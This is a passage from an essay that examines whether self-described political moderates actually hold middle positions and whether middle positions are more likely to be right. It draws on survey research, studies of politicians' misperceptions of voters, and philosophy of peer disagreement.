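The main simulation measured how large the error could be. It included 15,000 simulated voters who answered 75 questions, five in each of 15 policy areas. For a third of these voters, opinions in one area were unrelated to opinions in any other. For another third, a general ideology accounted for half of the variation in their opinions, and for the rest it accounted for all of it. The model labeled three-quarters of the voters whose opinions were unrelated across areas as one-dimensional. It also labeled about twice as many of them moderate as in either other group, although all three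 groups had the same share of moderate opinions on individual issues.

The simulation shows how badly the model can fail, but how badly it actually failed depends on how many real people have unconnected opinions, which is the question in dispute. In a more damaging test, Broockman and Lauderdale generated artificial surveys with the same correlations between answers as the real ones, but with every respondent drawn from one common pattern. There were no separate types to find, yet the model still labeled about the same proportion of respondents as one-dimensional. So we can't infer from the 73% how many people are really of that type.

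They also cite work in which a single left–right dimension explains only about 30% of the variation in people's opinions. This does not directly contradict the 73%, which is a share of people rather than of the variation in answers. A left–right dimension can describe someone better than the available alternatives and still predict their answers poorly.

Fowler and colleagues checked their results in ways that don't depend entirely on the model. They took questions left out of the analysis and counted an answer as extreme if fewer than 35% of people gave it. The one-dimensional moderates gave such answers much less often than liberals or conservatives did. If most of these moderates really had strong views on both sides, they would probably have given extreme answers more often.

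But yes-or-no answers don't show exactly which policy a person wants, and no model can fix that. In a 2010 survey, the one-dimensional moderates were the most likely to reject both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15. Someone who wanted to cut it to $3 would have given the same two answers as someone who wanted $14. To know whether people hold moderate views, researchers have to offer them moderate policies to choose from.

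In Broockman's earlier surveys, a person's strong views on opposite sides could average out to a middling score. People with a mix of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to support moderate policies than consistent liberals or conservatives were. This is direct evidence against treating a middling score as a set of moderate opinions. Broockman and Lauderdale propose going further by asking people detailed questions about many issues several times, so that researchers could tell lasting opinions from careless answers. Fowler and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

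The evidence suggests that a person near the centre overall may well hold centrist views, but at least a large minority don't, and their scores alone can't show which ones.

### The middle of the scale in two countries

Some people may choose the middle of the left–right scale because they dislike politics as it is. Clarke and colleagues, who found several kinds of people at the midpoint, first compared it with the points on either side. If people at the midpoint simply held views between left and right, their average answers to most questions should fall between those of their neighbours, but on several questions they did not. In both Australia and the United States, people at the midpoint were more likely than those one step to the left or right to think that politicians were out of touch, and they had more negative views of immigrants. On a graph, this pattern forms a W, with high points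 at both ends of the scale and in the middle.

About a third of the Australians at the midpoint were populists, and they explain part of the middle peak there. Removing them from the graph reduced the peak for the belief that politicians were out of touch, but made no visible difference for the question of whether immigrants were good for the country's culture. The populists also supported the death penalty more strongly than any other group at the midpoint.

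In the United States, only 10% of people at the midpoint fitted the populist pattern. Another 19% were about as interested in politics as the largest group and less cynical than the populists, but had rather negative views of immigrants. The American figures are the better guide to people like Maria, because only the American midpoint is labeled "moderate". But Clarke and colleagues sorted people using two questions about immigrants and four about politics and politicians, so the remaining 71%, who were in the largest group, could hold almost any view on taxes or abortion.

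### What moderates want from a party

Morris (2026), in *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation*, reports a study in which the firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe in their own words what their ideal political party would "argue for or believe in". A large language model then sorted each answer into one of five groups. Of all respondents, 30% fell into the left group, 25% into the right, 21% into one concerned with the cost of living and 17% into one hostile to the political system. The other 7% described a moderate party.

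Of the people who called themselves moderate, 8% asked for a moderate party. Calling themselves moderate made hardly any difference to their chance of asking for one.

This striking result is weaker evidence about people's opinions than it seems, because the model had to put each answer in a single group. An answer saying that a party should bring down rents and stop shouting could go into the cost-of-living group or the moderate one, and the total depends on how the model treats such cases. Morris had found the same general pattern in an earlier analysis, and a reader found it again with other survey data and a different model, so one model's quirks probably don't explain it. But all three analyses relied on a language model to read the answers.

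The kind of party people want also doesn't always show where they stand on the issues. A man with middling views on every issue might still want a party that talks mainly about prices. Maria might want only a small increase in the minimum wage but write "raise the minimum wage", which looks left-wing, because few people would think to add "but only a little". Morris thinks that many people use "moderate" to mean that they aren't extremists or that they dislike partisan conflict, and he doesn't conclude that they are lying about their ideology.

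### One label, many opinions

For *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026), the polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 10,357 American adults in November 2025 and sorted them into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about values. In six of the groups, at least 30% of members called themselves moderate.

| Group | Call themselves moderate | Some of the group's views |
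|---|---|---|
| Order and Opportunity Left | 59% | Want a larger government; 60% favor troops at the Mexican border |
| Left-Out Left | 55% | Think the government should ensure health care; 46% say billionaires are bad for the country |
| Tuned-Out Middle | 52% | Favor a larger government; lean conservative on same-sex marriage |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 50% | Conservative on economics; two-thirds want a path to legal status for unauthorised immigrants |
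| Unconventional Right | 46% | About half want to deport unauthorised immigrants; 56% want abortion legal in all or most cases |
| Loyal Liberals | 30% | 95% say the government has a responsibility to provide health insurance |

The first two groups lean left and together make up 30% of adults. The two groups on the right make up 23%, and the Tuned-Out Middle 9%. Multiplying these sizes by the shares in the table shows that self-described moderates in the two left-leaning groups are about 17% of all adults, those in the two right-leaning groups 11%, and those in the Tuned-Out Middle 5%.

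The last column shows the views of whole groups, and the members who call themselves moderate may be milder than the rest. But if 95% of Loyal Liberals think the government should provide health insurance, at most 5% disagree. Even if everyone who disagrees is a self-described moderate, at least 25 of every 30 moderates in the group hold the liberal view. Only 48% of the Unconventional Right share it, so moderates in different groups probably disagree about a central question of American politics.

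*The Shift Toward Extremity Among Self-Identified Moderate Partisans*, a preprint that uses American surveys from 1972 to 2024, makes a stronger claim. Among moderate Democrats and Republicans in 2020 and 2024, extreme answers about social benefits, health care and race were more common than midpoint answers. That would be less surprising if the count included both ends of each scale, because random answers on a seven-point scale would fall at one of the two ends twice as often as at the midpoint. "Moderate partisans" may also include people only moderately attached to their party, whatever they call their views. The finding fits the evidence that people who call themselves moderate can be far from the middle, as Hare and colleagues found for about a third of them, but it adds little about how many are.

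### Temperament and distance from the parties

Some people use "moderate" to describe a way of conducting politics. *How Moderates Describe Themselves* (Cato Unbound, 2019) draws on a historian's study of moderate Republicans, virtually all of whom defined themselves by qualities such as tolerance, pragmatism and willingness to compromise. The essay responds to the political scientist Jason Sorens, who argues that people should not confuse moderation with those qualities. Sorens may be right about how scholars should use the word, but understanding people who call themselves moderate requires knowing how they use it.

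A calm temperament may lead some people to call themselves moderate, but many people without one also use the label. Half of the Pragmatic and Polite Right call themselves moderate. In this group, 78% prefer gradual solutions to quick but risky ones, and only 5% like it when politicians on their side humiliate opponents. The Unconventional Right choose the label almost as often, yet 28% of them enjoy seeing opponents humiliated. Nearly half of them say that avoiding offensive language isn't important to them, compared with 29% of all Americans.

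Some people may call themselves moderate to say that they don't belong to either party. In Gallup's surveys, 47% of independents called themselves moderate, compared with 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans. Independents are also the largest group, at 45% of adults, so they make up about 60% of self-described moderates.

Some of these people may have left the parties because their own views lie between the parties' positions, in which case the label describes where they stand. For others, it seems to describe a lack of interest in politics. Among the Tuned-Out Middle, 46% rarely follow politics and only 35% see a great deal of difference between the parties. A survey researcher writing in Boston Review similarly reports that people who score at the midpoint often do so because their answers have no ideological content.

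Feeling unrepresented isn't enough to make people call themselves moderate. Among Leftward Progressives, the most left-wing of Pew's groups, 31% say that neither party represents them well, and 40% are independents or something similar who lean towards the Democrats. Yet 83% call themselves liberal. They have a clear alternative to the parties in mind, and "liberal" roughly describes it. The Left-Out Left feel unrepresented more often, at 39%, but have no such word for what they want. They think the government should guarantee health care and adequate retirement incomes, they doubt that politics will improve their lives, and most of them call themselves moderate.

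## How much a claim to be moderate shows, and how to check it

How much a claim to be moderate shows depends on how much more often people in the middle make it than other people do. Suppose 100 out of 300 people hold middle positions, and 60% of them call themselves moderate, as do 30% of the other 200. That makes 60 people from each group, so half of the self-described moderates are in the middle. Someone's claim to be moderate therefore raises the probability that they are in the middle from 33% to 50%. The likelihood ratio is 60%/30%, or 2.

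Now suppose the word is more popular, and 80% of those in the middle and 70% of the others use it. Then 80 people in the middle and 140 outside it use the word, and Maria's remark raises the chance that she is in the middle only to 36%. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.14, although she is just as sincere as before.

These percentages are invented, but a third is a realistic starting point. In Pew Research Center's *Table 1.1 Ideological Consistency* (2014), 39% of 10,013 Americans had a mixture of liberal and conservative views on ten questions about political values. The figure was 32% in a later Pew study, summarised in History News Network's *In polarized era, fewer Americans hold a mix of conservative and liberal views*.

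### The likelihood ratio in real surveys

Hare and colleagues found that 34% of self-described moderates were in the most liberal or most conservative quarter of respondents, so the other 66% were in the middle half. The middle half and the two outer quarters contain the same number of people, so the likelihood ratio is 66/34, or about 1.9.

Other studies reported only how closely people's labels followed their answers, but that is enough for a rough estimate. In *A Political Spectrograph*, self-placement accounted for 61% of the variation in people's average answers on policy, a correlation of 0.78. If both measures follow bell curves, someone in the middle third for self-placement has a 49% chance of being in the middle third for answers. In Zell and Bernstein's studies of young Americans, the correlation was about 0.57, which makes the chance 39%.

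The lowest ratio, about 1.15, comes from the study of what people want from a party. Morris reports that 8% of self-described moderates described a moderate party, compared with 7% of all respondents. Because both percentages are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 1.3.

| | Likelihood ratio of "I'm a moderate" | Chance of being in the middle, starting from 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: 60% and 30% use the label | 2.0 | 50% |
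| Invented: 80% and 70% use the label | 1.1 | 36% |
| Hare and colleagues | 1.9 | 49% |
| *A Political Spectrograph* | 1.9 | 49% |
| Zell and Bernstein | 1.3 | 39% |
| Morris (party wanted) | 1.15 | 37% |

The real figures are rough. Hare and colleagues' ratio is for the middle half of the public and may be different for the middle third. The estimates from correlations assume that people locate the middle correctly, but Zell and Bernstein's participants placed themselves too far to the right, which would lower the ratio. However, a quiz of 10 or 12 questions measures people's positions imperfectly, and a better measure would probably raise the ratio.

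In all these surveys, people described themselves because a researcher asked, whereas Maria called herself moderate in the middle of an argument, when it helped her case. If people far from the middle also call themselves moderate when they want to sound reasonable, the ratio is lower in arguments than in surveys.

The label also describes a person's politics in general, but Maria was talking about the minimum wage. In the 2016 to 2018 surveys that Fowler and colleagues analysed, 43% of all respondents gave the conservative answer to a question about environmental enforcement, and so did 43% of those in the middle third of the left–right line. Knowing for certain that Maria was in that third would not help anyone guess her answer to that question.

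### "Both sides attack me"

People often cite criticism from both sides as evidence that they are moderate. Maria's brother wants no minimum wage, and her friend wants to double it from $7.25 to $14.50. Both would criticise Maria if she wanted $9, but they would also criticise her if she wanted $1 or $14, so their criticism shows only that her view is somewhere between theirs.

Being criticized by both sides is weaker evidence of moderation the more people someone hears from. Suppose Maria discusses the minimum wage with 20 randomly chosen people, and everyone who wants a higher or lower figure than she does tells her so. If she is exactly at the median, she is almost certain to hear from both sides. At the 90th percentile, with a tenth of the country beyond her, the chance is still 88%, and at the 95th it is 64%. The likelihood ratio for being at the median rather than the 90th percentile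 is about 1.14. If she talks to 100 people, the chance at the 95th percentile rises to over 99%, and the ratio is practically 1. A politician or newspaper columnist, who hears from thousands, learns almost nothing about how moderate they are from being attacked by both sides.

Criticism from only one side is much more informative. If all 20 people wanted a higher minimum wage than Maria, she could be fairly sure she was near the bottom of the range.

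She might also compare how much criticism she gets from each side. If both sides are equally likely to speak up, equal criticism from each means she is at the median. But they may not be. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) reports that in a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. Suppose each constituent to a politician's right is 39% more likely to complain to her than each constituent to her left. If she adjusts her views until the complaints balance, she will believe she is in the middle when 58% of her constituents are to her left.

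### "Most people I know agree"

How much the remark "most people I know agree with me" shows depends on the speaker's friends. Galesic and colleagues give the example of a country where 60% vote red and 40% vote blue. If friendships there are strongly divided by party, a red voter's friends are 72% red and a blue voter's friends are 58% blue. Voters on both sides can then truthfully make the remark, so it is no evidence of whether the speaker is in the majority (its likelihood ratio is 1).

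In the version of the example with more mixed friendships, 63% of a red voter's friends and 56% of a blue voter's friends vote red. Only the red voter can now say that most of her friends agree with her, and she is in the majority. So the remark is good evidence that the speaker is in the majority if her friends are a fair sample of the country. Maria's friends probably aren't, and she may not know how unusual they are. They might also keep quiet when they disagree with her.

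"Most people I know disagree with me" is usually stronger evidence. People tend to have friends who share their views, so someone whose friends mostly disagree with them is probably in a minority in the country too.

### Politicians' guesses about voters

Politicians meet far more people than Maria does, and their jobs depend on knowing what voters want. If experience made people good at judging where the middle is, politicians should be good at it.

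In 2014, Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 people serving in or running for American state legislatures. They asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with certain policies, then compared the guesses with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost the same wording. The table shows the averages across districts.

| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average guess |
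|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some unauthorised immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |

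On all seven policies, the politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was. Sitting legislators, candidates who went on to win, and candidates in close races all made the same error. The 2012 pilot survey, which covered fewer issues, found the same kind of error about universal health care and abolishing federal welfare programmes.

Caution about percentages can't explain this pattern, because someone who shifts every guess towards 50% would guess too high when support is 46%, and the politicians guessed 37%. False consensus explains part of it, since Republicans made larger errors. In districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, Republican politicians thought on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one. But Democrats also overestimated their constituents' conservatism, which false consensus can't explain.

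Politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts were strongly related to actual opinion, with those in liberal districts giving more liberal estimates than those in conservative ones. Ordinary people's self-placements follow a similar pattern. However, the politicians put the middle of most districts too far to the right.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear too much from conservatives. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact politicians of their own party, so Republican politicians heard from a particularly unrepresentative group. Campaigns and elections also don't seem to correct politicians' errors about public opinion, according to a follow-up survey in an early version of the study quoted by Good Authority.

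The error also occurs outside the United States. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Averaged over all the policies, 81% of them overestimated how conservative voters were. The share ranged from 64% in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, to 92% in Canada. The politicians made much the same mistake about their own party's voters.

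Immigration was the exception. Politicians in Canada and Germany overestimated how liberal voters were about it, while those in Belgium and Switzerland again overestimated how conservative voters were. Right-wing politicians were not consistently less accurate than left-wing ones.

Pilet and colleagues also tested the explanation that conservatives contact politicians more. They asked citizens for their opinions on the same policies and whether they had contacted a politician in the past 12 months. Conservatives were not consistently more likely than liberals to have done so, except perhaps on pensions. Differences in who contacts politicians may therefore explain some of the American error but not the European one. Pilet and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as lobbying by business groups or conservative citizens expressing themselves more memorably, but did not test them.

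Other people with political expertise make different mistakes. An interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes research that found a large false consensus effect among political elites but less sign of a general conservative bias. The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views. It was not stronger in people who trusted partisan news sources, so someone who avoids partisan news may be just as likely to think the public agrees with them.

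These errors affect whether politicians think of themselves as moderate. If a legislator's constituents average 5 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) but she thinks they average 5.7, she will feel typical if her own views are at 5.7 and slightly left-wing if they are at 5. Her experience makes her more confident in that judgement but doesn't make it right.

### Placing voters one at a time

A different way of asking makes politicians' guesses much more accurate. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, studied 788 mayors, councillors and other municipal politicians in Canada. Each gave one number for the average resident's position on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). They also placed 20 tokens on the same scale, each standing for 5% of residents, as American partisans had done for the two parties. The researchers compared both answers with residents' average self-placement,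 which they estimated from 94,073 survey responses and census data.

When the politicians gave a single number, they placed residents 0.67 points too far to the right on average, but the average of their tokens was only 0.19 points too far to the right. For comparison, the gap between Canadian men and women on this scale is about 0.5 points.

The politicians answered the questions in random order. Those who gave their single number after placing the tokens were more accurate than those who gave it before, and that difference accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Placing the tokens had apparently made them think harder. The rest seems to come from the format, perhaps because people find it hard to turn a varied population into one number.

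The order of the tokens also showed that politicians' first guesses tended to be close to their own position, a tendency that had almost disappeared by the last five or six tokens. Politicians of all kinds then added too many conservatives. The two errors added up for politicians on the right but cancelled out for those on the left, who started too far to the left and drifted right, so the left-wing politicians' accurate averages were partly luck.

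The comparison depends on where residents placed themselves, and people may use the scale differently or describe themselves as more moderate than they are. This is less of a concern because an earlier survey found that the same kind of politicians also overestimated support for conservative positions on many specific policies. The experiment also didn't have ordinary residents do the same task, so it can't show whether politicians are better at it than other people.

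### Ways for Maria to check

Maria could use the tokens herself. Suppose she wants a minimum wage of $9. She imagines 20 people who represent the country and puts two tokens at no minimum wage, five at $7.25, four at $10, five at $12 and four at $15. Seven of the 20 are below her, so she is at the 35th percentile, just inside the middle third. She should place all 20 tokens, since the first few people she thinks of will probably be like her. But when Galesic and colleagues calculated people's percentiles from estimates of the whole population, the typical error was still about 23 points, so she can't be confident that she is in the middle third.

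A good poll is better because it replaces Maria's guess. Suppose one finds that 75% of people want at least $10 and 55% want at least $12. At most 25% want less than $10, so Maria is at the 25th percentile or below, outside the middle third. A poll that asked only whether people wanted an increase would have shown that she agreed with the majority, but not how far she was from the median.

Maria should write down her own figure before she looks at the poll, because learning where others stand can change people's own answers. In an experiment summarised by the Polarization Research Lab, people who were falsely told that others were extreme took more extreme positions themselves. If Maria reads that most people want at least $12 and then decides that she wants $11, she will be closer to the middle than she was when she made her claim.

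A reward for accuracy would probably help less than a poll. In Engelmann and Strobel's experiments, people who were paid for accuracy still neglected useful information when they had to work it out for themselves.

Maria could check her politics in general by saying how much she agrees with particular policies. This is a better test than rating herself from liberal to conservative on each issue, because it doesn't require her to decide what counts as moderate. Those ratings would mostly repeat her overall label, as they did for the people in *A Political Spectrograph*.

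Someone checking her own claim to be moderate would need to answer many questions and compare her answers with other people's. A person who tossed a coin to answer ten yes-or-no questions would give between four and six conservative answers about 66% of the time, so a short quiz would place many people with no consistent views in the middle. Even a reliable middle score could come from strong liberal views on some questions and strong conservative views on others.

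Maria could also ask other people to rate her view, since the liberals, moderates and conservatives in *A Political Spectrograph* gave political statements nearly the same ratings on average. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 points on the 100-point scale, but the average of 16 independent ratings has a standard error of only 20/√16, or about 5 points, compared with the 16 points between "centrist" and "somewhat liberal". She could write "The minimum wage should be $9" on a card and ask 16 people where it belongs, without saying that it is her view.

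Her raters don't have to be typical of the country for this method to work. If people of different politics place statements alike, her friends' ratings should be nearly as good as a stranger's. But the ratings measure only how liberal or conservative the statement sounds, not how many people agree with it, and an opinion that sounds centrist may be unpopular.

### What people do when they see their score

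A person who learns their measured position might stop calling themselves moderate, change their views or reject the result. The New York experiment by Strandberg and colleagues comes close to testing this. The 53 people in its control group saw their true scores, and most justified them. But the experimenters didn't ask how people had seen themselves beforehand, so we can't tell whether anyone learned something new.

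The people who saw false scores justified them just as readily, even though the researchers counted an explanation only if two judges both thought it clearly justified the score. For example, "My parents raised me to be open-minded" counted, but "I don't know" did not. Maria would therefore probably not notice if a badly designed quiz misplaced her.

A score might also change what people do. False feedback moved people's voting intentions towards the altered answers in the Swedish election study by Hall and colleagues, but not in a similar study in Argentina. Both studies used false scores, and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people learn their true percentile on a policy and are later asked whether they still call themselves moderate.

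## Whether a middle position is more likely to be right

Suppose a good poll finds that the median person in Maria's country wants a $9 minimum wage, as she does. She really is in the middle, so her argument now depends on step 3, the claim that moderate views are more likely to be right than other views.

"Right" could mean exactly right or nearly right. Suppose the best minimum wage is $0, $5, $10, $15 or $20, and each is equally likely. Someone who picks $10 has a 20% chance of being exactly right, and so does someone who picks $0. But the first person will miss by $6 on average and the second by $10, because no option is more than $10 from the middle one. Maria could therefore say "I'm probably not far wrong" without knowing anything about economics. To say that her view is more likely than her brother's to be exactly right, she needs some reason to think that the truth tends to lie near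 the middle of people's opinions.

### Position and confidence

The Certainty Trap's *There's Nothing Magical About the Center* distinguishes moderation, which is where someone stands, from humility, which is how they hold their view, so a person can have either without the other.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines a theist and an atheist who respect each other's judgement and agree to split the difference. Both become agnostics. If an atheist who gives God's existence a 10% chance split the difference with an agnostic who gives it 50%, they would meet at 30%. These are middling levels of confidence, not a third answer between "God exists" and "God doesn't exist", one of which is true.

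Some questions do have answers in between. Kelly also imagines two equally reliable thermometers, one reading 68 degrees and the other 72. He concludes only that neither owner should keep trusting their own reading over the other. Whether 70 is the best estimate depends on how the thermometers go wrong. If each is usually off by a couple of degrees in either direction, 70 is a good guess. If one is exact and the other is stuck, the temperature is 68 or 72, and 70 is wrong. Maria's $9 is likewise wrong if either her brother or her friend is exactly right.

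### The weight of an ox

The classic evidence for a middle position comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where people paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 of the guesses and reported a median of 1,207 lb, against an actual weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found small copying errors. The corrected median was 1,208 lb, and the ox's weight and the mean guess were both exactly 1,197 lb.

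A short piece of algebra explains how a mean can do so much better than the people behind it. Call a guess g, the mean of all the guesses m and the truth t. Each person's error is the sum of two parts:

g − t = (g − m) + (m − t)

Now square both sides and average over everyone. The product of the two parts drops out, because the guesses' distances from their own mean add up to zero. What remains can be rearranged as

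(m − t)² = average of (g − t)² − average of (g − m)²

The last term is the variance, a measure of how much the guesses differ from one another. So the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance.

Suppose three people guess 40, 60 and 110, and the truth is 80. Their errors are −40, −20 and +30, so their average squared error is 966.7. The mean guess is 70, and the guesses are 30, 10 and 40 away from it, so their variance is 866.7. The difference is 100, which is the square of the mean's error of 10. In Plymouth the mean had no error, so the average squared error of the individual guesses equalled their variance. Their standard deviation was 61.9 lb, so a typical guess was wrong by about that much.

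Because a variance can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. This is true however bad the guesses are. If the truth in the example were 500, the mean of 70 would still do better than the individual guesses do on average, but it would be off by 430.

Galton's figures also show that guesses near the middle were close to the true weight, which was at about the 45th percentile. Everyone between the 35th and 65th percentiles was within 28 lb of it, while the person at the 5th percentile was 123 lb too low and the person at the 95th was 96 lb too high. Someone who knew only that their guess was near the middle would have had good reason to think it was close, which is what Maria needs from step 3.

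Political opinion differs in important ways from the competition, where Galton noted that the guesses were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory" and that the guessers wanted the prize. He thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the crowd was made up of experts. Galton replied that the number of entries and the wildness of some guesses suggested otherwise, but admitted he had no facts to test this.

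In Maria's case, there is also no measurement to check an average against. Two people could agree about how a $9 minimum wage would affect pay and jobs and still disagree about whether to have one, because they care about those effects to different degrees. The average of their figures would be a compromise, and not obviously an estimate of anything. Some philosophers go further and treat sentences about what the law should be as expressions of approval, like cheering for a team, which can't be right or wrong. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, replies that this view has few defenders now, and that many people in political arguments think their opponents are mistaken, which implies that there is something to be mistaken about. If so, averaging might still help, but nobody can check the result by measurement.

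### When equals disagree

Philosophers have studied a two-person version of this question. Suppose two people with the same evidence and equal ability reach opposite conclusions. According to the equal weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Kelly names Adam Elga as a defender of this view and David Christensen as sympathetic to it.

One argument for giving a peer's judgment the same weight as your own uses horse races. You and a friend, whom you consider as good a judge as yourself, watch a series of close finishes and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose you are entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict each time you disagree. After 100 disagreements, you should think you were right in about 70 of them and conclude that you are the better judge, even though you never learned the official result of any race. It seems absurd to discover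 your own superiority this way, so you should have been 50% confident in each disagreement.

Kelly rejects the equal weight view. He holds that what people should believe depends on all their evidence, including both the disagreement and what they knew before it. Suppose two jurors hear the same case, and the evidence makes it 20% likely that the accused is guilty. One juror says 20% and the other 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But the evidence from the trial hasn't changed, and the first juror read it correctly, so it seems wrong that she should move as far as the second. Kelly also thinks the same evidence can sometimes justify slightly different levels of confidence. If 70% and 68% are both reasonable, and the two people who hold those views know it, neither has a reason to move.

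The dispute is still open. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* takes Kelly's challenge seriously but concludes that something close to equal weight must be correct. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, says that conciliationism has received severe criticism, and even an "obituary", and offers a new defence of it.

The equal weight view, which tells people how to respond to disagreement, helps Maria less than she might expect because it applies to moderates too. If a third of the country wants no minimum wage, a third wants $9 as she does, and a third wants $14.50, she disagrees with two-thirds of the country, just as her brother does. Having people disagree with her from both sides does not by itself entitle her to more confidence than he has.

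It is also unclear who counts as an equal. As Joshi explains Elga's position, you should judge another person's reliability on a question without relying on your own reasoning about that question, but you may use your opinions on other matters. If Abby thinks Claire is wrong about guns, taxes and immigration, she has some reason to think Claire is a worse judge of abortion than herself. Under the equal weight view, she should then change her view on abortion very little.

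Even a reasonable compromise can leave both people a long way from the truth. Joshi (2024), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, describes two medieval doctors looking for a cure for the plague. Both do worse than chance, but each has reason to think that both do better. When they disagree, they should moderate their views somewhat. Doing so could be entirely rational and still lead them to a useless treatment.

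### Overconfidence and extreme views

Even if middle positions are not in themselves more likely to be right, people at the extremes might tend to reason worse. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, built a mathematical model in which overconfidence leads to more extreme ideology, higher voter turnout and stronger attachment to a party. They tested it on a national sample of over 3,000 adults and found strong support for its predictions.

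Overconfidence could make a position more extreme, for example when someone counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a man thinks the best minimum wage is $10, then reads a study that puts it at $16. If he trusts the study as much as his first opinion, he should settle on $13. But if he hears about the study from ten friends and counts it as ten separate findings, he will settle on about $15.45, the average of his own $10 and ten reports of $16. He has become surer of the same evidence and moved further from where he began.

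Dorst's *Centrists are (probably) less biased* makes a related case with a simulation. Each simulated person has a "cognitive flexibility" between 0 and 1, the chance that they take account of a new piece of evidence. They all begin with random opinions about a quantity whose true value is 40%, and the more flexible ones end up closer to that value.

In this simulation the truth is near the middle of the scale. If it were 95%, flexible people would gather near 95%, and someone still at 50% would probably have ignored a lot of evidence. So the people who do well in the model are those who respond to evidence, and they will be centrists only when the evidence points that way. Being near the median of other people's opinions might still be a good sign if enough of those people are flexible.

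Ortoleva and Snowberg's result is about averages, and it modestly supports step 3. If extreme opinions come partly from overconfidence, learning that someone's view is extreme is a reason to trust their reasoning a little less. But a moderate hasn't necessarily reasoned well, since people can also end up in the middle by not thinking about the question or by wanting to look sensible. Centrists can be overconfident too. The Certainty Trap describes thoughtful centrists who attribute extreme views to echo chambers and so never have to consider the arguments for them. In *Centrist Bias in Polarization Research*, Keskinturk warns scholars against the similar habit of treating the middle answer on a survey scale as the politically sound one.

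### Shared errors and moving middles

Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. Suppose each person's opinion about the best minimum wage is the truth, plus an error that everyone shares, plus a private error of their own. If the shared error is b, the private errors have a standard deviation of s, and there are n people, then the expected squared error of the average is

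b² + s²/n

If 10,000 people have private errors of $5 and no shared error, their average will typically miss by 5 cents. If they have also all read the same misleading study, which makes their figures $3 too high, the average will miss by $3, and adding more people won't help. The median person will also be $3 too high. The person with the right answer will be at about the 27th percentile, because their private error cancels the shared one.

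*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports an error of this kind among art professionals, who sorted 90 twentieth-century artworks into price ranges from under $1,000 to over $1 million. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, while the majority verdict was right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and sensibly leaned towards a low price, but a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter.

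The middle can also move for reasons unrelated to the truth. The midpoint between Maria's brother's position and her friend's is $7.25, but it would be $10 if her friend asked for $20. The effects of a minimum wage on workers and employers would be the same either way, so $7.25 and $10 can't both be the most likely answer just because each is halfway. Lists of common fallacies therefore include the argument to moderation, the inference that a position must be right because it lies between two others. An advocate who understands this can ask for more than they want so that a compromise ends up closer to what they do want.

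Galton preferred the median to the mean because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The median is also harder to manipulate. If someone had added a guess of a million pounds to the Plymouth entries, the mean would have risen by more than 1,200 lb and the median would hardly have changed. But the median will still move if many people adopt an extreme view, whatever their reasons. So the middle of a set of opinions is informative only to the extent that people reached those opinions by looking at the question for themselves. A brother and a friend, or two parties bargaining over a bill, may not have reached their positions that way.

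### Questions without a middle

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is guilty, someone can be moderate only by being unsure or by siding with the majority, so step 3 becomes the claim that majorities tend to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this holds when people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 25 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time.

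Majorities have been badly wrong on moral questions. Most Americans once opposed interracial marriage, which hardly anyone in either party would now ban. Past compromises often look no better. In the 1850s, one American compromise between abolishing slavery and allowing it everywhere was to let the settlers of each new territory vote on it. Quillette's *The Spirit of Centrism* (2017) raises the problem of what a centrist should do when the extreme position is correct.

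These cases show that the middle can be wrong, but they don't show how often. People remember the abolitionists because they were right, and have forgotten most of the other small movements of the time. The settlers' vote was also closer to the truth than the opposite extreme of protecting slavery everywhere. When no one yet knows which extreme is right, the middle may still be the best protection against a very large mistake, although in this case the compromise left people enslaved.

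An essay in Mere Orthodoxy defends a centrism that avoids some of these problems. Its centrist considers what the strongest political traditions offer on each issue and sides with whichever has the better case, rather than looking for a midpoint. Such a person can give a plain yes or no and can join the abolitionists. But their position is no longer a middle one, so Galton's ox and other evidence about averages don't support it, and it is only as good as their judgement on each issue.

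### The answer that is more popular than people expect

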